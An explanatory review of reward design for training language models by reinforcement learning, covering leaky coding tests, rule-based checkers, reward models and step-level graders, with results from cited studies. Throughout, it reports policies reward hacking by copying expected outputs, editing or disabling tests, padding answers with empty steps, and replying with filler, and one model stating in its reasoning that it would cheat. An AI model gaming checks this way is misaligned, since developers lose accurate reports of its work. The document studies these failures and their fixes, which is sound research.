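Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much weak tests harm training. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with everything else the same. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. Zhang checked all 2,821 responses that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger set, and found real bugs in about 48% of them. The other failures reflected quirks of the tests.

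Yet on new tasks, the models trained with weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the others. The share of false positives didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without introducing new ones, at least for small models and short runs.

Larger software tasks give wrong programs more ways to pass. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined solutions that had passed their tests and been used to train a coding agent. Rajan ran 873 solutions that differed from the reference fix, and 19.4% of them behaved differently from it on a case that the task description covered. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes and the rest of the differences to be harmless or unclear. Some wrong fixes recognised a test's input and returned the expected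 result without correcting the fault.

An agent with access to a computer may also be able to change the tests. Researchers trained two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of mostly coding tasks with exploitable rewards. They did not tell the models about the exploits and used no KL penalty. Both models learned to hack, for example by copying expected outputs or altering test files. GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. When the researchers added an instruction forbidding cheating, reward and hacking fell briefly, then rose again.

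Reward hacking carried over to some unfamiliar tasks, particularly in programming, but on others the models tried one exploit and gave up. Scores on tests of wider misconduct, such as sabotage, stayed close to zero. The models had learned a range of exploits and were somewhat inclined to use them, but they had not become generally malicious.

### When training amplifies a flaw

Zhang's false positives stayed level during training, but the hacking by Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS increased. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) also reports an increase, on puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of several trains and has to find a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checking program only tests whether the rule gives the right direction for each train shown, so a model can pass by listing the names of the eastbound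 trains.

To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, left everything else the same, and checked the answer again. A real rule still works after the change, but a list of old names fails. Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3 sometimes submitted lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. Together, the models submitted 40 lists in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini submitted none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

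These model families differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. Helff and colleagues got stronger evidence by training two copies of a model, each with a different checking program. A gap between the two scores appeared midway through training with the usual program and kept growing, but it stayed near zero with the program that renamed the trains.

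Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a possible explanation for why some flaws spread and others don't. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted certain wrong answers. They varied how many problems the checker accepted the same wrong answer for, while keeping its total number of errors constant.

Under the ideal policy with a KL penalty, responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the share of rewarded responses that are wrong should not change. In practice, the model uses the same weights for every problem. If the checker accepts a kind of wrong answer on one problem, that kind tends to become more likely on the others, and it tends to become less likely if the checker rejects it.

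In a simplified version of the analysis, the wrong answer spreads if the share of problems it is accepted on is higher than the policy's current pass rate. With a pass rate of 60%, an answer accepted on 80% of problems tends to spread, and one accepted on 10% tends to disappear. The pass rate rises during training, so an exploit can spread at first and then decline.

The experiments broadly matched this prediction. Wrong answers made up about 12.8% of rewarded responses at the start. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%. When the same answer worked on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% on average, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With GRPO, an exploit that worked everywhere raised the share by 66 percentage points.

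Li and colleagues suggest that Zhang saw no growth because each weak test accepted different mistakes, whereas tampering with the test files can work on almost any task. They haven't tested this idea on a real language model. Their own model had only about 100,000 parameters, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the learning rate.

A developer may not be able to detect this growth from the reward itself. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, proves that even a complete training record gives no advantage in detecting errors that the checker accepts. It proposes getting independent judgements on a sample of responses and using them to correct the training.

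### Repairing a program and repairing a network

A developer can find and remove the cause of a flaw in a program. Ray (2026) demonstrated this in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* by generating wrong responses to deliberately flawed checkers and adding one condition at a time. One checker assessed the model's requests to software tools, which had to be in a structured format.

| What the checker requires, cumulatively | Wrong requests accepted, out of 500 |
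|---|---|
| All the necessary fields | 437 |
| The right tool name | 374 |
| The right values | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Nothing outside the request itself | 0 |

A maths checker improved in the same way. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses when it took the first number it found, 28 when it required a clearly marked final answer, and none when it also read numbers strictly. The test covered only responses that Ray generated, so the checker could still have other flaws.

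Ray also tested Math-Verify, one of the programs in the study by Huang and colleagues. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the correct value without giving it as a marked final answer. So although its precision on ordinary responses was over 99%, it had a flaw that a policy could learn to exploit. A stricter program rejected all 60 and accepted all 40 correct responses, but it could read only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. It could therefore produce more false negatives on a wider range of answers.

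When a reward is computed by a program, a developer can fix an exploit by adding a condition, then read the change, rerun every earlier test and confirm that the exploit no longer works. A neural network can't be fixed this way, and retraining it can also change how it judges other responses. Huang and colleagues, for instance, found that further training made a small answer checker more accurate but also easier to fool.

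This advantage depends on being able to write down the missing condition. A rule can count how often a required word appears, but it can't check whether the text makes sense. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier attempts to solve this by adding a learned reward model or a language model that checks whether the response follows the instruction. These additions may help, but they again give the policy a neural network to exploit.

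### Whether the distinction holds for agent tasks

Agent tasks are a harder test of this distinction because each one comes with its own tests and software. Rajan had language models try to pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the tasks correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of them and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Tests that one model can't game may therefore be gamed by a stronger one, such as the same model later in training.

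Repairs could also go wrong. Language models wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 61.9% of those tests also rejected the reference fix. A language-model judge classified seven tasks as repaired when only one was. Rajan got much better results by keeping only tests that accepted the reference fix and rejected the wrong one, which produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one agent's training data. Programs therefore keep their advantage for known exploits, because running the repair shows whether it works.

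Finding all the exploits is hard. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, spent 404 hours of engineering work repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and found that, after a single round of attacks, a wrong solution could still pass 23 of them. When the researchers trained GPT-OSS 120b, they built one environment with tests that the model could not overwrite or special-case, and they expected it to need real reasoning to get around them. The model instead disabled the software that ran the tests.

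In an agent task, the reward depends on every part of the computer that the agent can change, so fixing the test program alone isn't enough. Isolating the checker from the agent can help. Rajan cites a project that repeatedly attacked and repaired checkers in an isolated environment, which reduced Claude Opus 5's success at exploiting a set of command-line tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%. In Rajan's own tests, an attacking agent failed to exploit any of 61 scientific tasks, even though their checkers hadn't undergone such repairs.

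## Scalar outcome reward models

An outcome reward model learns from examples of better and worse responses, and can give any response a single number, whether or not a correct answer exists. A rule can only reward what someone has written as a program. DeepSeek used two outcome reward models to train R1 on general requests, and its published example of reward hacking involved the helpfulness model.

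### Building a reward model

To make a reward model, developers replace a language model's output layer with a small "head" that gives one number. In the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, the head has two linear layers and sits on top of a model that can already solve maths problems.

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses. For a question $x$ with a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, training minimises

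$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It is 0.69 if the two responses have the same score, 0.13 if the preferred one leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Pairs that the model ranks the wrong way therefore change its weights most.

Because only the gap between two scores matters, a score of 3 may be good for one question and poor for another. GRPO can use such scores because it only compares responses to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek report that introduced GRPO, describes this as an advantage of the algorithm.

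The pairs can reflect correctness instead of people's preferences. The Qwen team collected six responses to each of 618,000 maths problems and checked the final answers. If two of the six are correct, they form eight pairs with the four wrong ones. The team dropped problems where all six responses were right or all were wrong, since those give no pairs. It wanted the reward model to assess the reasoning as well as the answer, but the labels only record whether the final answer matched, so a lucky guess counts as a good example, as it does under a rule-based reward.

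### Why a policy can find responses the model overrates

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov et al., 2025) measured how often a maths reward model accepts wrong answers. Three language models each answered 250 problems chosen to be hard for programs to mark. The paper then tested several matching programs and AceMath-7B-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on the 750 responses. The reward model counted as accepting a response if its score reached a threshold.

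| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Most conservative matching program | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best matching program | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

With a low threshold, the reward model accepts far more correct answers than any of the programs, without using a reference answer, but it also accepts almost half of the wrong ones. At the highest threshold, it accepts fewer correct answers than the best program and still accepts nearly one in five wrong answers.

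How much this harms training depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose the policy writes 16 responses and the reward model accepts them at the rates for threshold 7. If 8 are correct, it accepts about 5.0 correct and 1.4 wrong responses on average. If only one is correct, it accepts about 0.6 correct and 2.7 wrong ones, so four out of five accepted responses are wrong. A learned reward is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where the policy has the most to learn.

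These figures describe ordinary responses, before any policy has trained against the reward model. If the responses that the reward model overrates share an irrelevant feature, such as length, each training update makes that feature more common, and the next batch contains more overrated responses. This doesn't require the policy to have any knowledge of the reward model. Developers may not notice, because they can't tell from a single number whether the score rose through better reasoning or through the irrelevant feature.

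### Learned rewards for maths before R1

DeepSeek trained a maths model with a learned reward about a year before R1. *DeepSeekMath* describes a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on about 144,000 questions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Training used 64 responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04, which is 40 times that of R1-Zero. The trained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH, and it outperformed its starting model on every benchmark in the report.

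DeepSeek also compared training methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. GRPO with a learned reward did better than a simpler method that trains the policy on its own responses that a rule marks as correct. This doesn't show that the learned reward was better than the rule, because the algorithms also differed. The simpler method reinforces all correct responses equally and never makes wrong ones less probable. A fair comparison of the rewards would have required running GRPO with each.

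In the same report, DeepSeek tried retraining the reward model as the policy improved. It later gave the resources needed for such retraining as a reason for avoiding these models. It collected new responses from the improved policy, trained the reward model further on these and a 10% share of older data, then continued training the policy. *DeepSeekMath* reports a significant improvement over two rounds, most of it in the first. This is consistent with the reward model becoming outdated as the policy changes, but further training of the policy might have helped even with the old reward model.

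The Qwen team combined its reward model with a rule. If $r_m$ is the reward model's score and $r_v$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

Correct responses get a reward between 0 and 1, and wrong ones between −1 and 0, so a wrong response can't score higher than a correct one, no matter how much the reward model overrates it.

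GRPO can still reinforce a wrong response, because it makes any response with an above-average reward more probable. Suppose 2 of 16 responses are correct, and the reward model gives both a score of 0. It gives 2 of the wrong responses a score of 4 and the other 12 a score of −4. The correct responses then get a reward of 0.50, the two overrated wrong ones get −0.12, and the rest get −0.88, for an average of −0.61. The corresponding advantages are +2.28, +1.01 and −0.55, so GRPO reinforces the two overrated wrong responses along with the correct ones.

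The reward model is also the only source of differences in reward when the responses to a question are all right or all wrong. The Qwen team made all-wrong groups unlikely by keeping only 66,000 problems that earlier models had answered correctly 2 to 5 times out of 8. At a success rate of 25%, a group of 32 responses would be entirely wrong only once in 10,000 times. But all-correct groups become common as the policy improves. At a success rate of 95%, they make up 19% of groups, and from those the policy learns only to favor the correct solutions that the reward model scores higher.

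The report's main results compare finished models, so they don't show how much the combined reward contributed to training. They do show that the reward model is good at choosing between responses on some benchmarks. On MATH, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.6% with a single response, 87.1% with a majority vote over eight, and 88.5% when the reward model chose one of the eight. But on a set of multiple-choice science and maths questions, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 80.8% with one response, 84.9% with the vote, and 80.1% with the reward model's choice. Picking from eight responses is also a much weaker test of a reward model than thousands of training updates towards a higher score.

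*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, compares a rule-based reward alone with the same reward plus a reward model's score. The developers trained the model with PPO on the 7,473 GSM8K training questions, for about 100,000 responses per run. A correct answer earned 10 points, and in some runs they added the reward model's score to this. They repeated the comparison at six strengths of the KL penalty. The rule-based reward alone gave better results on GSM8K, and adding the scores made performance noisier, especially on the average of all benchmarks. The developers advised against using the scores.

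That test is stronger evidence against careless mixing than against learned rewards for maths in general. If a reward model's score is simply added to the rule's, wording the model favours can offset a wrong answer, which Qwen's formula prevents. The developers also found that average benchmark scores typically fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, even with the rule as the only reward. Training on one kind of task can therefore damage other abilities even when there is no learned reward to exploit.

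### R1's models for helpfulness and safety

DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on pairs of responses to the same request, which DeepSeek-V3 had compared. It instructed V3 to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes in the two responses, and then consider which was more helpful, relevant and concise. V3 judged each pair four times. DeepSeek randomised the order of the responses each time, because language models tend to favour a response for its position. It then averaged the judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which left 66,000 pairs for training.

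DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses over the whole dataset, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour longer ones. This is a sensible precaution, but because the lengths were balanced only overall, the model could still learn to favour long responses to one kind of request and short responses to another. Random ordering and length balancing also don't remove V3's other preferences, such as for a certain tone or layout, which the reward model would learn.

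DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts, each with a response labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. The training was "pointwise", using single responses instead of pairs. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model evaluates both the reasoning and the final response, since harmful content can appear in either. The helpfulness model evaluates only the final response, to keep the reward from interfering with the reasoning.

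Each general request belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and only the matching reward model scored the response. A refusal could therefore earn a high reward on a safety request even if a helpful and harmless answer was possible. Rules still scored the reasoning questions during the 400 steps in which DeepSeek used these models.

### The reward-hacking experiment

DeepSeek's evidence for hacking is the run in which the helpfulness reward rose while Codeforces results fell, shown in a single graph in the supplementary information. The graph's step axis runs to 700 and its reward axis from 3 to 5. The Codeforces axis, which gives the share of problems the policy solves on one attempt, runs from 0.28 to 0.36, so the fall is at most about 8 percentage points. Guo and colleagues present the fall as a sign of reward hacking, which they say can show up as worse performance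 on complex reasoning.

The graph shows that the reward stopped tracking the model's overall quality. It is weaker evidence that the policy exploited flaws in the helpfulness model, because Codeforces measures programming, which the helpfulness model never learned to assess. The *Tulu 3* results show that other abilities can decline even when the reward is a rule. To distinguish hacking from this kind of side effect, DeepSeek would have needed a gold score for helpfulness itself, such as people's ratings of responses from different points in the run. If those ratings had fallen while the reward rose, the evidence of hacking would be much stronger.

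The description of the experiment also omits the size of the policy, the mix of training questions and the number of runs. The graph does not show how a reward model for mathematical correctness would have performed.

### What the preference rewards achieved

The final stage of training, which included general requests and their rewards, raised R1's scores by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 16.7 points on Arena-Hard. As a rough comparison, an earlier stage that focused on reasoning raised the AlpacaEval score by only 5.7 points, from 50.1% to 55.8%, while the Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. More training on reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the final stage's gains.

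It is less certain that people would have found an equally large improvement, because GPT-4 Turbo judges both benchmarks and, like the helpfulness model, evaluates only the final response. IF-Eval instead uses a program to test whether each response follows instructions about matters such as format. R1's score on it rose from 78.1% to 83.3% in the final stage, after almost no change in the reasoning stage. So at least some of the improvement doesn't depend on a model's judgment, although Guo and colleagues link it to instruction-following data and not specifically to the preference reward.

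Guo and colleagues also cite R1's ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous responses. Those votes compare R1 with other companies' models, so they can't show how much R1's last stage of training contributed.

### Direct comparisons since R1

Tao and colleagues ran the kind of test that DeepSeek's reports lacked. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on sets of 2,000 problems using a maths reward model, a rule, or both. On tests with hard-to-mark answers, it scored 54.6% after training with the reward model, 57.1% with the rule and 66.3% with both. The reward model did worse than the rule, but only by 2.5 points, and the experiment was small.

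The combination puts the reward model's scores into one band around 0 for responses that the rule rejects and another around 1 for those it accepts. It also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely, so the mixture of rewards may not account for the whole gain. Mixing the rewards probably helped because the rules missed so many correct answers to these problems. When a rule rejects every response to a question, the reward model can still favour the better attempts. Tao and colleagues found that blending the two rewards without separate bands made training unstable. The *Tulu 3* developers had similarly found that adding scores introduced noise.

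*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports a more favourable result for learned rewards. Its judge is a language model of about 26 billion parameters with a new head. It reads a question and a response, but no reference answer, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. It writes no text, so it works much like a scalar reward model, except that its output is meant to be a calibrated probability, so that, for example, about 80% of the responses it rates at 0.8 are correct.

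To calibrate the judge, Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted two parameters using 1,024 labelled responses from other models. They also asked each question with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps on MATH problems, changing only the reward between runs. One control used the judge's underlying language model but took the probability from its ordinary next-token output. Another gave rewards at random, because earlier research had found that some Qwen models improve at maths even with random rewards.

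| Reward | Score on MATH-500 after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Same language model without the new head | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Rule with the reference answers | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge did as well as the reference answers, within the margin of error. The random reward made little difference, so the improvement came from the content of the reward. The gap between the calibrated and ordinary judges was too small to be conclusive.

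Agnihotri and Kapoor also recorded whether each training response was correct, which gave them a gold score throughout the run. The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, and the gap didn't grow. Average response length rose from 837 to 1,056 tokens, but it rose by almost the same amount when the reward came from the reference answers. The added length therefore seems to come from learning to solve the problems rather than from exploiting the judge.

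Several features of the experiment made hacking less likely. The run used 256 responses per step and 25,600 in total, about one for every 200 in R1-Zero's training. The judge was 15 times the size of the policy, whereas R1's helpfulness model had the same architecture as R1 itself. The experiment's version of GRPO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small, meaningless difference in the judge's scores stays small. Agnihotri and Kapoor did only one training run for each reward and did not train a policy against a conventional scalar reward model.

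They did compare their judge with such a model on fixed sets of responses. Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 26 million preference pairs, picked the better response 95.1% of the time on the RM-Bench benchmark, compared with 89.1% for the calibrated judge. But on single responses that were either right or wrong, it was correct only 66.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the judge. Part of the difference may come from the Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't put scores for different questions on a common scale, and part from the judge's larger size. A high score on a preference benchmark doesn't guarantee that a reward model can recognise correct answers.

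The calibrated judge was less reliable on hard problems. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed, and the judge also gave partial credit for correct steps. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% when it trained with the reference answers, a difference within the margin of error. The judge's estimated chance of a correct answer averaged 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. It accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones. Because most answers were wrong, these rates imply that about two in five of the answers it accepted were wrong. The judge did not accept a larger share of the wrong answers as training went on, so the policy had not learned to exploit these errors by step 50.

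## Process reward models and proof graders

A process reward model, unlike an outcome reward model, scores every step of a solution, so training can favour sound steps and discourage faulty ones. DeepSeek tried such models while developing R1 but abandoned them. In November 2025, however, it published a model trained to write proofs using rewards from a learned grader.

### How steps get their scores

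Developers train a process reward model on solutions with a label on each step. People can supply the labels, as they did for PRM800K, a widely used set of labeled solutions to MATH problems. It has about 265,000 examples, excluding those that overlap with test problems.

Labelling steps by hand is slow and expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo estimation instead. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model finish it several times, and check the final answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used eight continuations per step. A "hard" label marks a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the reference answer, while a "soft" label is the share of continuations that do. Developers can also have a language model judge each step directly.

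The trained model reads a question and a partial solution and scores the latest step, often between 0 and 1. In the simplest scheme, the training algorithm adds the scores up. If $p_k$ is the score of step $k$ in a solution with $K$ steps, the total reward is

$$R = c \cdot \text{correct} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k$$

where "correct" is 1 if a rule accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, and $c$ sets the weight of the rule. Each step gets credit for its own score and for every reward that comes after it.

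### R1's objections

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It says that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and that a process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking". It adds that these failures don't prove the approach can't work.

Developers usually split the text at blank lines to get around the problem of defining a step. Zhang and colleagues did this, and so does *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which trains process reward models from final-answer labels. But the policy controls where the blank lines go, so it can change what the reward model counts as a step by writing a whole solution as one paragraph or spreading a line of arithmetic over ten.

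For the claim about hacking, the R1 report cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who studied only scalar models that score whole responses. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared three months before R1, is more relevant because it reports hacking in policies trained against process reward models.

DeepSeek acknowledged that process reward models are good at reranking several responses to the same question and at guiding a search, but judged these advantages limited compared with the extra computation the models add to large-scale reinforcement learning. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested reranking on MATH problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had answered 1,024 times each. A single response was right 42.4% of the time, a majority vote 57.4%, and the response their process reward model scored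 highest 62.6%. None of those responses came from a policy that had trained against the reward model. When Cheng and colleagues used the same reward model in training, the policy learned to exploit it within a few hundred steps.

### Errors in the step labels

Monte Carlo estimation measures whether a model can still reach the right answer after a step, which is different from whether the step is correct. Suppose a step is labeled "correct" if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. If the step contains a mistake but the model recovers in 20% of continuations, the step is labeled "correct" 83% of the time. On a hard problem, a sound step may lead to the right answer in only 10% of continuations, in which case it is labeled "wrong" 43% of the time. Better models recover from more mistakes, which makes false "correct" labels more common.

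Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models on labels from different sources and tested them in two ways. In the first test, the models had to find the first error in a solution or recognise that there was none. The F1 score for this test is high only if a model does well on solutions both with and without errors. In the second test, the models chose the best of eight responses, and a choice counted as a success if its final answer was right.

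| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, public Math-Shepherd dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled continuations, the team's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, with the least data. It had no advantage in choosing among eight responses, where a simple majority vote scored 66.2% and beat all four models. Choosing among responses is scored only on final answers, so a model can do well by recognising right answers while overlooking bad reasoning. When a solution had a right answer but a faulty step, the Math-Shepherd model identified the error 3.8% of the time and the human-labelled model 38.2%. Several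 publicly released process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses, which suggests that they had become close to outcome reward models.

To reduce the errors, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the sampled continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 examples, and training on them worked about as well as training on the judge's labels for the full set. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger filtered set scored 73.5 at finding errors and 67.6% at choosing from eight solutions. Even their 72-billion-parameter model missed the error in about 42% of solutions with right answers and faulty steps, so a policy could still earn high scores for many of them. The study didn't include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how quickly a policy would find those solutions.

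In the study, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 at finding errors when asked to act as a judge, higher than any of the process reward models. It is a reasoning model with no special training for the task.

### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Even with accurate labels, a policy can exploit a reward that sums step scores by adding more steps. Suppose a solution to the dice question has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and a correct final answer adds 5, for a total of 7.6. Another solution gets similar step scores but miscounts and reaches a wrong answer, so its total is only 2.6. If the policy adds 40 empty steps such as "Let us continue" to the wrong solution, and each scores 0.2, its total rises to 10.6. That is higher than the correct solution's total, and more padding would raise it further.

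Gao, Xu and colleagues found this behaviour when they used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions from the maths dataset MathInstruct. They gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1. On a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored over 0.95 although they computed nothing. It then kept adding steps of a single word or an emoji. Those steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20 in the published example, and the response's total reward was 146.42.

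They tried two repairs. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.85, the three real steps in the dice example earn 0, −0.05 and 0, and each empty step earns −0.65, so padding costs reward. "Delta" gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing, because the rule already rewards the final answer. The terms cancel when added up:

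$$(p_1 - p_2) + (p_2 - p_3) + \dots + (p_{K-2} - p_{K-1}) + p_{K-1} = p_1$$

The total is 0.9 for the dice solution with or without the padding.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Rule alone | 30.6% |
| Rule and summed step scores | 11.2% after one epoch |
| Rule and normalised step scores | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
| Rule and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
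| Rule and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Rule and step scores with both | 31.4% |

After one epoch, or one pass through the training questions, the model trained with summed scores was much worse than before training. Normalising the scores, as DeepSeek had done in its earlier maths work, only delayed the decline. The runs with Clip, Delta or both lasted all five epochs without collapsing, but the best of them beat the rule alone by less than one percentage point.

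Gao, Xu and colleagues then used both repairs on six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Adding the repaired scores to the rule-based reward improved all but one of the measures they reported. They also tested more common remedies on artificially padded solutions and found that a fixed penalty per step, or dividing the reward by length, could still favour some kinds of repetition over the correct solution.

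### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng and colleagues removed the incentive to pad by judging a solution by its worst step. The minimum of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 is 0.8. An empty step with a score of 0.2 lowers it to 0.2, and an extra step with a score of 0.95 leaves it at 0.8. No added step can raise it. If $w$ is the worst step, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(p_t, \dots, p_K) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

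Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, because they led to it, and later steps get nothing.

In practice, the method, called PURE, uses a smooth approximation. It multiplies each score by a weight proportional to $\exp(-p_k/T)$, with $T = 0.1$, so that low scores count most. The dice solution gets a total of 0.842, and adding a step with a score of 0.95 raises it to 0.855. A small incentive to add high-scoring steps therefore remains, but the total can never exceed the highest single score.

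One of their training examples shows the difference between summing and taking the minimum. A model wrote three planning steps and six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Summing gave the planning steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave all six calculation steps negative credit. Training on these credits teaches a model to plan without ever solving anything. Taking the minimum gave every step negative credit, with the most going to the first wrong step.

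Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with 512 responses per training step. Their process reward model was trained on PRM800K. They compared it with a rule-based reward and with a mixture of the two, in which only 800 of the problems had reference answers. When they summed the process reward model's scores, training collapsed at step 25, even with the mixture. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training.

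With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and matched the rule-based reward's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many steps. On the 7-billion-parameter maths model, training with the rule-based reward averaged 48.3% across five benchmarks, and training with the mixture averaged 53.3%. The paper gives 49.3% for the process reward alone, but the five scores it lists average 48.3%, the same as for the rule-based reward. Most of the mixture's lead comes from AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0% for the rule-based reward. Without AMC23, the gap is 0.6 points. The mixture also beat the rule-based reward on the other two models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so it probably helped.

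These results come from each model's best checkpoint. When the policy trained on process rewards alone, the rule-based score fell sharply from step 270 while the process reward kept rising. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model reads from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when no solution follows. Taking the minimum of the step scores doesn't prevent this, because a response with one harmless step has no bad step to lower its score.

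Every run that used only process rewards ended in hacking, which Cheng and colleagues call inevitable in that setting. Their results support R1's claim better than the source R1 cites does, though only for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Step 270 is also early, at 2.6% of the length of R1-Zero's run, which had the same number of responses per step.

They fixed some of these failures. In one version of the algorithm, the baseline penalised responses with more steps, so the policy learned to write the whole solution as a single step. Computing the baseline over tokens fixed this. Adding reference answers for a tenth of the problems stopped the empty responses, and training with the mixture of rewards was then about as stable as training with the rule-based reward. The maths models were trained for 500 steps.

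The mixture could still fail. In a run with doubled process rewards, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that ended in the right answer. They passed the rule-based check, and the process reward model's training data contained nothing like them. Training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first repetitive responses. Marking these responses as wrong didn't help much, because the policy shifted to kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

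### Updating the process model during training

Retraining the reward model as the policy changes is an obvious defence, but R1's report objected to the cost. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, reduced that cost with a method called PRIME, which needs no step labels. It relies on a result from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). A second language model $\pi_\phi$ learns to predict whether the final answer is correct, and the reward for each token $y_t$ is

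$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the response so far and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. A token that $\pi_\phi$ considers twice as likely as the reference model does earns 0.69β, and one it considers half as likely earns −0.69β. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum over a whole response is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The token rewards come from splitting up this sum, so nobody has to define a step.

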